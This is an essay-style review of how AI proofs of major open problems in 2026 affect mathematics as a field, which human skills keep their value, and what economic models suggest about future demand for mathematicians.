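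### The case for welcoming the solutions

OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. On 21 September, it added that the model had surprised its own mathematicians and that they had discussed how to help the field prepare and adapt. If a company knows that its model can solve a type of problem in three hours and says nothing, students could build theses around such problems without knowing the risk. That risk is a good reason to disclose what the model can do, but a weaker reason to release hundreds of solutions at once, because a smaller sample with an accurately reported success rate would have given much the same warning.

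In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) argues that mathematicians should not be sad about losing their famous problems. Even a complete solution of the Langlands program would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. In Calegari's view, central problems mark the limits of what people understand, and solving them lets mathematicians explore beyond those limits.

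Calegari's own favourite example is the number

$$\zeta(3) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{3^3} + \frac{1}{4^3} + \cdots$$

Roger Apéry proved that the number ζ(3) is irrational. His proof has inspired Calegari for over 30 years because it suggests a hidden connection between two kinds of mathematics. Calegari cares much less about the result itself. He hopes AI will free mathematicians from being stuck on the first natural conjecture they can't prove.

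He was responding in part to Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, who reported that the October release claimed solutions to every major open problem he had mentioned in public. Duminil-Copin had expected some of them, but "not all of them. Not all at once." Calegari answers with the example of the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for it in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, about two decades too early. The classification succeeded, but interest in the subject fell because its famous problem had been solved. Good questions remained. John Conway's favourite was why the largest of the 26 exceptional groups exists at all.

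This history supports both Tao's fear and Calegari's hope. Human mathematicians produced the classification over many years, with the talks and training that involved, yet much of the field still lost interest. Calegari proposes that departments, when hiring, reward people who return to a "finished" subject.

The Navier–Stokes problem provides some early evidence for his view. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working on it after OpenAI's announcement, and by 20 November they had proved that the equations can break down with no outside force, a result that OpenAI's September proof did not cover. But they were unusually well placed to continue, with years of expertise and excellent access to AI. Researchers without those advantages might have given up.

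*Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) offers a different reason for optimism. Guillen follows a group of social scientists who describe large models as a cultural technology, a way for people to use what other people have learned. On this view, a new idea in a model's output comes from the shared work of mathematicians and should be a source of communal pride. Guillen thought Buckmaster's credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa seemed to support this. But Guillen deliberately sets aside funding and training, and communal pride doesn't help an individual who needs a job.

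Buckmaster hopes that the competition will fade. He told a reporter that "the game is up", meaning the race to be first to solve a famous problem, and added that mathematics would continue. He compares OpenAI's proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer that the public couldn't use, but today a phone plays much better chess. If a 10,000-agent search becomes similarly cheap, being first will be weak evidence of anyone's ability, and the pressure to publish quickly could ease.

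That depends on hiring committees finding something else to reward and on access becoming widespread. Neither had happened by the end of November. Meanwhile, the race between AI companies had sped up, and Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with OpenAI's October release.

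## Which human skills keep their value?

If a solved problem is weak evidence of talent, mathematicians need other reasons to hire and fund one another. Most list similar skills that people should keep, but they disagree about how soon AI will match people at those skills. In October 2026, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences issued a release naming five tasks that "will remain essential" for people: identifying promising questions, providing key ideas, assessing the reliability of AI-generated results, developing understanding, and translating discoveries into wider use (quoted in Tao 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*).

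One skill on the Academy's list looked doubtful within three weeks because, according to Alpöge, Claude provided many of the key ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Academy represents mathematicians and has an interest in finding them indispensable, so the claim that a skill will keep its value needs a separate argument for each skill.

### Three questions about each skill

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao points out that each mathematician had to do nearly all the work of framing problems, finding strategies, carrying them out, verifying the results and writing them up, without the specialization that is normal in industry. AI and formal proof could fill gaps in a team, so somebody with good conjectures but weak technique could still contribute. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in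 mathematics*, expects a similar separation but for a different reason: AI already does many of these things faster and better than people.

If the skills can be separated, we can better judge the value of each by asking whether it is scarce, how well AI can do it now, and whether its value depends on a human doing it.

The third question matters most in the long run. Machines replaced people who did arithmetic for a living because customers only wanted the answers. Chess programs have been better than any human for about 20 years, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. The answers below are rough judgements as of December 2026.

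| Skill | Is it scarce? | How well can AI do it? | Does its value depend on a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Increasingly | Hardly tested | Partly, since people decide what they want to know |
| Judging what matters | Yes | Poorly in one test from another field | Partly, for the same reason |
| Building theories and definitions | Very | Few clear examples | Mostly not |
| Confirming formal statements | Yes, for new definitions | Good at finding errors | Only in settling what somebody meant |
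| Explaining and digesting | Yes | Worse than at proving, but improving | Explanations don't, understanding does |
| Teaching | Mentoring is | Good at answering questions | Partly |
| Working with users | Yes | Little evidence | Mostly not |

### Choosing problems

Tao's view that promising problems had become the scarce resource has wide support. As early as July, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) suggested that mathematicians might spend less time on procedures and more on deciding which problems deserve attention.

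In *The Future of Mathematics*, an October 2026 guest post on Tao's blog, Avigad argues that mathematicians are in a good position because they choose the questions, grade the solutions and favour the ones they like best. This is convincing as far as preferences go, because an AI system can't show that people are wrong to want to know why the primes behave as they do.

But choosing a problem also involves predicting whether it can be solved. Ryu picked the question about Nesterov's method partly because specialists cared about it and partly because it looked within reach. An AI system that had attempted thousands of problems might make that prediction better than any person.

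In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect society to need mathematicians to formulate and prioritize questions, but they concede that AI may eventually become better at this too. They argue that people would still have to take part, because the purpose of finding truths is to expand human knowledge. On this argument, people would keep a role in learning the answers, but they wouldn't need to have the best ideas about what to ask.

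### What TasteVal measured

Researchers often call the ability to make such choices "taste". *TastyBench*, a project that tries to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested tactical taste in machine-learning research.

They wrote eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, did the programming. This kept skill at coding out of the comparison. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and could not use AI to design their experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, and the best expert attempt at each task set the standard.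 The main measure was

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average speed multiplier of 2.3, so a result that took an expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be slight. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An average attempt cost $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

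These results are evidence against the claim that taste as a whole is beyond machines. It is unclear how far they carry over to mathematics, because TasteVal supplies two things that mathematicians often lack. The first is a fixed problem, which means that TasteVal doesn't test strategic taste, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. The second is a quick and reliable score for each attempt. The search for elliptic curves of high rank has such a score, as did the card-shuffling project. For most theorems, no score shows whether somebody who has proved three of five lemmas is nearly finished or at a dead end.

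Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. Still, the drop suggests that some of the models' apparent taste comes from having a clear target.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined existing components, as the better models did, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent much.

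The strongest experts kept one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1. They first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers, so it could treat a chance change in the score as an improvement.

### Judging what matters

Mathematicians choose a problem before anyone knows the answer. When hundreds of answers arrive, somebody also has to decide which ones deserve attention. If each result took a month to understand, one mathematician would need 31 years to get through the 372 in OpenAI's October release.

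According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Gowers suggested in July that a mathematician's main job could become selecting from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing books about the selection.

The closest test of whether AI could select worthwhile research comes from AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models shown pairs of research proposals preferred the one that experienced researchers preferred. Human agreement was about 77%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing, which would score 50%.

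However, the researchers' preferences might have been wrong. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) quotes a 1964 letter about a new book by Serge Lang, in which Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, compared Lang to "a pig broken into a beautiful garden". Siegel feared that such abstraction would destroy mathematics before the end of the century. The abstract style became standard, and a model trained to match Siegel's judgments would have rejected some of the most influential mathematics of its time.

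In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) proposes leaving much of this judgement to a "Mathematical Universal Machine", which would measure progress while publications mainly helped people understand. Runge considers AI already better than the best mathematicians at proving and validating results. A machine could plausibly track which results support which others far more thoroughly than citation counts do. People would still have to define what counts as progress, and Siegel and Lang would have defined it differently.

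### Building theories and definitions

Avigad's main example of work that AI could not have learned to do by solving problems is a lecture by Bernhard Riemann. Riemann had to give the lecture to qualify as a university teacher, and in 1853 he offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics. Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for.

Riemann used the lecture to introduce manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary flat space close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. He also concentrated on properties that you can measure from inside a space. Suppose you walk from the North Pole to the equator, follow the equator a quarter of the way round the world, and walk back to the pole. Each corner of this triangle is a right angle, so its angles add up to 270° instead of 180°. You could discover from this that the surface is curved without leaving it. Decades later,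 this approach was central to Einstein's general theory of relativity.

Following a suggestion by Matthew Ballard, Avigad argues that no system of training by rewards could have evaluated Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear. This is a good argument against using rewards to train a model to invent theories. But Riemann learned from existing mathematics rather than from such rewards, and Avigad accepts that current models have absorbed the canon "just as young mathematicians do". A model might acquire some judgement about definitions in the same way, without a reward for each good one.

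In early October, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Avigad gave Ballard's view that AI had so far solved open problems by cobbling together available techniques. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib社区正式确认Alpöge与Claude合作的黎曼猜想形式化证明正确* (2026), the Oxford number theorist James Maynard described that proof as AI running the last stretch after decades of accumulated human work. Alpöge would probably put more weight on the new steps. Either way, no AI system seems to have produced a definition that large numbers of mathematicians have adopted.

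That gap is weak evidence about the future, because mathematicians take years to adopt a definition. Felix Klein, a young mathematician when Riemann's lecture finally appeared in print in 1868, recalled that much of it had seemed "dark and difficult to understand".

Theory building is also valuable to AI developers. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that AI owes its success to mature theories and textbooks (quoted in *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, Simons Foundation, 2026). But a useful definition is just as useful if a machine produces it. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), Venkatesh speculated that automation could lead to drastic rewriting of the conceptual language of mathematics. If machines did this well, the skills of human theory builders would keep their value only as long as they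 could keep up.

### Confirming what a formal statement means

Few people know both Lean and a research subject well enough to check formal statements in that subject. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from 32 mathematicians who met in October, recommends that subject experts guide the construction and maintenance of formal libraries.

AI can do part of the checking by testing definitions on familiar cases. Suppose someone defines a prime as a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself. This accidentally makes 1 a prime, so numbers no longer have a unique factorization, because 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. A one-line test in Lean would expose the mistake:

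`example : ¬ Nat.Prime 1 := Nat.not_prime_one`

The line states that 1 is not prime and cites the proof. It works with Mathlib's definition, but no such proof could exist for the faulty one. An AI system can write hundreds of tests like this in the time a person needs for a few. But the tests catch only mistakes that a person or an AI system thought to check for, and for a new concept, perhaps only its inventor knows the right answers.

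Demand for experts who can vet definitions depends more on the number of new definitions than on the number of theorems. Once experts have vetted a definition and added it to Mathlib, thousands of later theorems can use it without another check. An expert's work becomes more valuable as people build on it, but it also leaves less vetting for other experts to do.

*Ascertaining Learning*, an October 2026 paper on university mathematics, criticizes the broader hope that AI will generate mathematics and people will verify it. Some checks are bounded, such as substituting an answer into an equation, but judging a research-level argument requires nearly the same competence as producing one. The paper applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation", in which operators who let a machine do the routine work lose the skills they need to take over when it fails. Students who rely on AI may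 never acquire those skills and may not notice when an argument needs checking.

A Lean proof reduces this problem because its users need to understand only the statement and its definitions. The paper's objection still fully applies to arguments without Lean code.

### Explaining and digesting

The Riemann proof showed how far AI's explanations lagged behind its proofs. Romero quotes Alpöge's own description of the 250,000-page written version as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, called the release "garbled", and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why something is true and that the proof did not explain this at all.

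Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist, expected mathematicians to digest the proof within five years, according to Huxiu. Maynard was 98% or 99% sure that it was correct, but did not expect it to change how people do research until they really understood it. Neither was commenting on the much shorter version that Sernau's group posted a few days later.

AI currently explains mathematics poorly, so good explainers are scarce. Gowers has proposed giving more credit to the people who explain machine results and integrate them into the subject than to those who generate them. In a shorter version of their essay, Etingof and Gerovitch also expect mathematicians to interpret AI's results and to use AI for a "big cleanup" of the literature. That would mean fixing errors and gaps, reconciling conflicting conventions, and noticing when several people have found the same result under different names.

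AI may soon do much of the cleanup well, because it involves comparing large numbers of texts. Skill at explaining proofs also becomes less scarce if students learn as much from a machine's account as from a specialist's. But nobody can understand a proof for someone else, and as Thurston and Cohn argued, that understanding is much of the point of mathematics. A mathematician might therefore spend as many hours as before learning what a theorem means, but earn less from explaining it to others.

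### Teaching

Mentors who can take a student from a vague interest to independent research are much harder to find than people who can teach first-year calculus.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect demand for human teachers to continue because people are social and educational institutions change slowly. They note that universities still teach in person even though students have long had excellent texts and lectures online. This history is limited evidence about the effect of AI tutors, which, unlike recorded lectures, can answer questions at any hour, as some early-career mathematicians have already found. In-person teaching may also have lasted partly because students need a degree, which free videos don't give them.

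The stronger argument concerns intellectual development, because someone has to make sure that students do the thinking themselves. AI could help by giving hints instead of solutions, but a student who can get the full solution from another chat window may need a person's company or expectations to keep working on the problem.

One proposal is a small research lab that combines AI with human teaching. A faculty member and a group of students would first discuss a problem while the students took notes. The faculty member would then ask AI to respond to the notes, and different students would study and check different parts of its answer. The group would write up its ideas in a shared document and revise them with comments from people and AI. Success would depend partly on the mathematics and partly on how much the participants had learned. The proposal is untested, but it would keep people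 practising the skills that *Ascertaining Learning* predicts they will lose.

### Working with users of mathematics

Most people who need mathematics start with a practical problem rather than a theorem to prove. Suppose a clinic wants to reduce waiting times, and three patients arrive together needing 10, 20 and 60 minutes. If the doctor sees the shortest case first, the patients wait 0, 10 and 30 minutes, an average of about 13 minutes. In the opposite order, the average is about 47. Seeing the shortest case first always minimizes the average wait for people who arrive together, and an AI system could prove it. But if patients with short problems keep arriving all day, the one who needs an hour may never see the doctor. A good applied mathematician would ask whether the average wait is what the clinic cares about.

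That question can also come from a language model, but there is little evidence of how often it would. If the advice is equally good, the clinic has no particular reason to prefer a human adviser, though it may want a person who can take responsibility for the advice.

In his essay of 24 August, Avigad warns that the real danger to mathematicians is that disciplines that now look to mathematics for guidance may turn to AI instead, and that mathematics would then lose much of its legitimacy and appeal. He wants mathematicians to contribute new methods and not just use AI as customers. Language models, for example, are an inefficient way to mechanize reasoning. Having one multiply large numbers by writing out each carried digit takes far more work than using the right algorithm, and mathematicians have been devising efficient methods for centuries.

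Many of the people best equipped for this work have left academic mathematics. Avigad reports that young mathematicians who learned machine learning and formal methods often went to AI companies because their papers in computer science venues did not help them get jobs in mathematics.

Mathematicians could also lose this role before AI can take it over. In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, Hofer (2026) recalls hearing that Japan joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, only on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. Hofer takes this as a sign that mathematics was not guaranteed a place, and speculates that officials who believe AI can do all the mathematics will invite mathematicians only after making the important decisions.

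### How earlier predictions turned out

Much of the case for these skills depends on what AI can't do yet, and mathematicians' statements of that kind have become outdated. In slides from November, Avigad recalls saying in talks as late as January 2026 that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics, though he expected it to in the long term. By November he described the field's daily practice as disrupted.

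In an interview, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried student that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'", because he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea or concept. The New York Times published the interview on 7 February, and The Star reprinted it as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

In *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) answered what seems to have been the same letter five days later. He didn't disagree with Hairer but warned that the state of the art could change quickly. A few months earlier, he would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem. He compared AI to an early-career graduate student and expected further change to come "slower rather than faster", but progress over the next ten months was much faster than he expected.

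Hairer's statement combined an observation with a forecast. The observation may well have been right in February, but it would be much harder to defend after the unit distance counterexample in May or the chain of lifts that Claude proposed for the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast is harder to judge, because "safe" could refer to jobs, to the subject or to its appeal. By the time of First Proof's second round, Hairer's objection had moved from ideas to exposition. He told The Washington Post that "everybody's impressed", but complained that confirming the AI's proofs took a lot of effort and that it didn't write "in an honest way".

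The guess of about 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, which people attribute to Tao, is a weaker example. It circulates second-hand, without his wording or any conditions he may have attached, so it shouldn't count as a failed forecast. The Metaculus estimate of 2035 is better documented, and it was still off by nine years a week before the event.

These cases aren't a random sample, since people like to repeat failed forecasts. Bessis, for one, came close in April when he imagined a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. But the errors by Avigad, Fortnow and the Metaculus forecasters were all in the same direction. The claim that AI has never chosen a great problem or invented an important concept may be correct and still be a poor basis for planning a career.

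### Work that people value because people do it

*The Dialectical Theorem* (October 2026), a dialogue about the future of universities, assumes for the sake of argument that AI alone can solve any problem that a human and AI could solve together. One speaker doesn't believe this is true now or will be soon, but argues that society would want expert mathematicians even if it were.

Chess has already gone through a similar change. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a program could beat a program playing alone. The human partner supplied skill that the programs lacked, so as the programs improved, the partner stopped adding anything and interest in these mixed contests faded. Contests between people continued, because spectators valued them for having human players.

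De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the sense that many people apply to chess and Go. The four functions that Etingof and Gerovitch give mathematics help to separate the two kinds of value:

- Discovering fundamental truths doesn't need a human if the aim is only to have the truths on record.
- Providing tools for applications doesn't either, as long as the tools work.
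- Serving as part of human culture does, because a culture that nobody takes part in is only an archive.
- Developing people's analytical thinking does too, since a machine's exercise does nothing for a student's mind.

Mathematics differs from chess in that one published solution ends the search for everyone. A chess program's games don't spoil a game between people, and the rules forbid players to consult the program. Avigad writes that it is hard to find the motivation to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. People can still enjoy learning a proof or explaining it to a friend, but they can't preserve the pleasure of finding it first by agreeing to work without computers.

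Responsibility also depends on people, at least for now. AGMAI describes a long-standing norm that authors understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a Dutch draft published on 27 November, insists that responsibility for understanding a result, judging its value and standing behind it must "remain human". Progress in AI can't refute this demand, because it is about how people should organize mathematics. But users could ignore it, especially where a Lean proof gives them more confidence than an author's signature.

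Etingof and Gerovitch also argue for keeping human experts because nobody can predict which expertise will be needed, and society can't create experts quickly. They compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town pays for even when nothing is burning. The argument is strongest if AI might fail in ways that only an expert would notice, or if a few companies control access to the best models. But in their view, people can keep this competence only by exercising it constantly, so society would have to pay some mathematicians to do research that AI could finish sooner.

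## Will cheaper proofs reduce the demand for mathematicians?

Society may not keep paying mathematicians, even if it has good reasons to, and forecasts disagree. On 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ken Ono of the startup Axiom Math told students at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that "might not even exist", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Two weeks later, Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, argued the opposite in a post on Tao's blog, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026).

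People could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about its effect on jobs, because cheaper proofs can either raise or lower the demand for human work.

### From the cost of a result to total hours

Suppose that a result takes 100 hours of human work and AI cuts this to 20. If people want the same number of results as before, 80% of the work disappears. But when results are cheaper, people may want more of them. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e. If P is the price of a result and N the number people want, a simple version is

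$$N \propto P^{-e}.$$

With e = 1.5, a price cut of 1% raises the number wanted by about 1.5%. If the price falls in proportion to the hours, it drops to a fifth, and people want $5^e$ times as many results. Each takes a fifth of the time, so total hours change by a factor of

$$5^e \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 5^{\,e-1}.$$

The table starts from 1,000 results a year, or 100,000 hours of work.

| Elasticity e | Results wanted | Total hours at 20 each | Change in hours |
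|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | −80% |
| 0.5 | 2,236 | 44,700 | −55% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 11,180 | 223,600 | +124% |

The best-known example of highly elastic demand is coal. As Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, more efficient steam engines made coal useful for so many new purposes that people burned far more of it.

Nobody seems to have measured e for mathematics, and it probably differs between payers. An agency with a fixed research budget behaves as though e were 1, since it spends the same amount whatever a result costs. It gets five times as many results and pays for the same number of hours, as long as it doesn't move money from salaries to computing.

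Demand for proofs is also likely to become less elastic as results accumulate. Ryu knew ten people who would appreciate a solution to his problem, and those ten could not study 11 times as many theorems a year.

The elasticity hardly matters when the gains in speed are small. If AI makes all mathematicians 15% faster, the most that Pixton estimated for his own research, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut total hours by about 7% and an elasticity of 1.5 would raise them by about 7%.

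### When one human step remains

The calculation above treats every hour of work as equivalent. In practice, AI takes over some tasks and leaves others to people, which can make the remaining human work more valuable.

In some processes, if one step fails, good work on the others is wasted. The standard model of this is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Mathematics is often like this, since one false lemma can ruin a 50-page proof.

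Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to AI. A job consists of n tasks, and the value of the output is the product of their qualities. A worker with H hours divides them equally, and quality is proportional to time, with a constant a. If machines then do k of the tasks with quality θ, the worker can spend all H hours on the rest:

$$\left(\frac{aH}{n}\right)^{n} \;\longrightarrow\; \theta^{k}\left(\frac{aH}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

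Suppose a mathematician spends one day a week on each of five tasks: choosing a problem, proving, checking, writing up and explaining. Each task has quality 1, and output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. If AI does the first four tasks equally well, the mathematician has five days for explaining, which raises the quality of that task, and therefore output, to 5. Even if AI does the four tasks with quality 0.7, output rises to 0.7⁴ × 5 ≈ 1.2. With quality 0.6, output falls to about 0.65.

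The model overstates the benefit of extra time, because five days' work on an explanation rarely makes it five times as good, but the general point doesn't depend on that figure. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many people it will displace. These measures add up the tasks AI can do as if they were independent. Harris reported in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (September 2025) that "mathematician" was on a list by Microsoft researchers of the 40 jobs most likely to be affected by generative AI, but being on that list doesn't show whether there will be more or fewer mathematicians.

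More output per mathematician doesn't guarantee more jobs. If each mathematician can produce five times as much well-explained mathematics but people don't want five times as much, fewer mathematicians could meet the demand.

### When AI can do the last step

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) studies what happens when machines can do everything, using a model with two essential tasks. As long as one task needs a person, better machines make human work scarcer and better paid, and workers' share of income rises towards 100%. Once machines can do both, that share falls towards zero.

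Growiec uses photography as an example. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak and automated parts of its business for decades. Instagram was founded by a team of 15. The comparison exaggerates the change, because Instagram relied on phones that other companies made, but it shows why a long period of rising demand is poor evidence that demand will last.

The change could also be abrupt. Imas points out that an employer who automates one of a worker's 20 tasks must still pay the worker, while one who automates the only remaining task saves the whole salary. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to invest in automating the last task. A reader's comment on the essay predicts that office workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable.

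In the same model, the worker has some protection against being replaced. In the five-task example, the mathematician now explains results with quality 5. A machine that explained them with quality 1, as the mathematician used to, would cut output by 80%. An employer would accept that only if the saving was worth more than the lost quality.

The last step depends on who is paying. For an engineer who wants a reliable answer, it may be confirming that a formal statement matches the question. For a university that wants its students to understand the subject, it is the students' own learning, which can't be automated.

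### Which tasks disappear

Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. When automation removed an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work took more expertise, so fewer people qualified and wages rose. When it removed the expert tasks, more people could do the job, and wages fell as employment grew. These effects are relative to the economy as a whole.

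| Occupation | Tasks that remained | US employment, 1980 to 2018 | Typical real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Solving problems, making decisions | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Counting, stocking, weighing | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Pixton's AI takes over coding, formatting and searching, which are the less expert parts of his job. If his experience were typical, Autor and Thompson's results would suggest fewer mathematicians with higher pay. But AI that finds proofs removes what used to be the most expert part. If the remaining work is easier, more people could do it, for lower pay. Sahai remembers fellow students who gave up on research because they understood new ideas too slowly, and some of them might have had a place in a profession where speed mattered less. If the remaining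 work is judging difficult arguments, however, it may take as much expertise as before.

Autor and Thompson's model assumes that e is above 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work. Universities also set salaries and posts less flexibly than most employers of clerks, so mathematicians' pay might stay almost the same while the number of jobs changed a lot.

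### Who pays mathematicians

Few mathematicians are paid per result, so cheaper proofs affect most of them only if universities, funding agencies, donors or companies change what they pay for.

Teaching funds many mathematicians' jobs, and demand for it depends more on the number of students than on the cost of proving theorems. D'Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, describes departments that need inexpensive instructors for crowded introductory courses and use graduate students, whose teaching helps to fund their stipends. Such a department has a reason to admit graduate students even if it has no use for their theorems, but that reason weakens if AI can teach the courses acceptably. D'Agostino cites a Duke study in which many graduate instructors relied on structured scripts to save preparation time, and scripted teaching is probably the easiest kind to automate.

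Endowments are more secure because, as Etingof and Gerovitch note, donors gave the money specifically for academic mathematics and universities generally cannot use it for anything else. Since endowments often pay for senior professorships, they protect individual posts better than a whole career path. They also don't keep people in those posts. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono held an endowed chair at the University of Virginia before he took leave to join Axiom Math.

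Companies have long hired mathematicians who leave universities. Etingof and Gerovitch expect companies to keep valuing these mathematicians' analytical skills, and see new work in applications such as AI safety. But the good employment record they cite comes from a period when only people had those skills, so it is weak evidence about demand for mathematicians in a market where AI offers similar skills.

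Public funding for mathematics may depend most on how mathematicians describe their work. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that society has long supported pure mathematics for the knowledge it provides and will have the same reason to do so when AI takes part. The economist Joshua Gans is less sympathetic in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026). He responds to the Fields medallists' claim that the work matters more than the solution by asking why, in that case, the Millennium prizes offer large sums for solutions instead of paying people to work. An August opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) suggests responding with more credit and funding for teaching, explanation and shared tools such as mathematical libraries.

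What funders pay for has changed before. In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak notes that the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi and the Medicis supported Galileo. Medieval universities mainly taught. States began to pay for pure research only from the seventeenth century onwards, through royal academies and research universities. Some mathematicians had day jobs, such as Fermat, who practised law, and Newton, who worked at the Royal Mint. Barak concludes that funding can change again. The history supports him, but it shows only that mathematics can survive a change of patron. A system of wealthy patrons and day jobs might still produce mathematicians as good as Fermat while employing far fewer people than universities do now.

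Barak also argues that nobody can predict which research will be useful. In 1940, G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory had no warlike purpose, but the field later became the basis of public-key cryptography. This unpredictability is a reason to fund curiosity-driven research, whether people or machines do it. Barak argues for keeping people involved because, if useful results take decades to appear, a university that replaced its mathematicians with AI would not find out for decades whether it had made a mistake.

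### Posts and grants in 2026

Data on jobs and grants can't yet show whether AI has reduced demand for mathematicians. Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had awarded 6,200 grants by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 by the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The value of its commitments fell from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion in a year. These figures cover all the fields the NSF funds, and Quinn links the slowdown to the Trump administration's disruption of research funding, not to AI.

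Dartmouth College will admit no doctoral students in mathematics in 2027, though it usually takes seven to nine a year. D'Agostino reports that the college is trying to cut its spending by $50 million. She argues that AI makes Dartmouth's programme more valuable because the programme trains people to explain mathematics, but she doesn't suggest that AI caused the decision.

Nobody appears to have published a count of mathematics posts advertised in autumn 2026. There is one for linguistics. Deal (2026) found in *Job market update, fall 2026* that advertisements for professor-track jobs between 1 July and 15 November had recovered slightly from 2025, but this was still the third-worst start to an academic year on record. The decline in linguistics goes back ten years, so if mathematics posts also turned out to be scarce, AI would be only one possible cause.

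A better test would compare mathematics with fields that depend on similar budgets but where AI has changed research less. If posts fell by 30% in mathematics and 20% in those fields, the extra ten percentage points would be a rough estimate of AI's effect. Even this estimate would mostly reflect what universities expected when they approved the posts, in many cases before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

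### Buying compute in place of postdocs

*The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics* (Abbes and Miller, 2026) compares AI to an occupying power that is "commandeering our resources and threatening our livelihood". One fear is that administrators will move money from postdocs to computing.

Postdocs are the easiest researchers to cut because they have temporary contracts, so a university can choose not to replace them when they leave. An administrator who judged research by the number of theorems proved might also be tempted to spend the money on computing instead, since a postdoc's annual cost would buy an estimated 6 to 59 AI solutions.

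Suppose a department spends $1 million a year on ten postdocs and moves $200,000 of it to computing. At the same rates, it gets between 12 and 118 solutions and keeps eight postdocs. If a postdoc needs a month to understand each solution, 12 solutions would occupy one postdoc for a year, and 118 would take more time than all eight have. Once the postdocs have no time left, more computing would only add unread proofs, which is a problem only if the department wants people to understand its results rather than just a longer list of theorems. A department that wants this understanding needs both computing and people, and the bottleneck model suggests that it should spend more on people once it reaches that limit.

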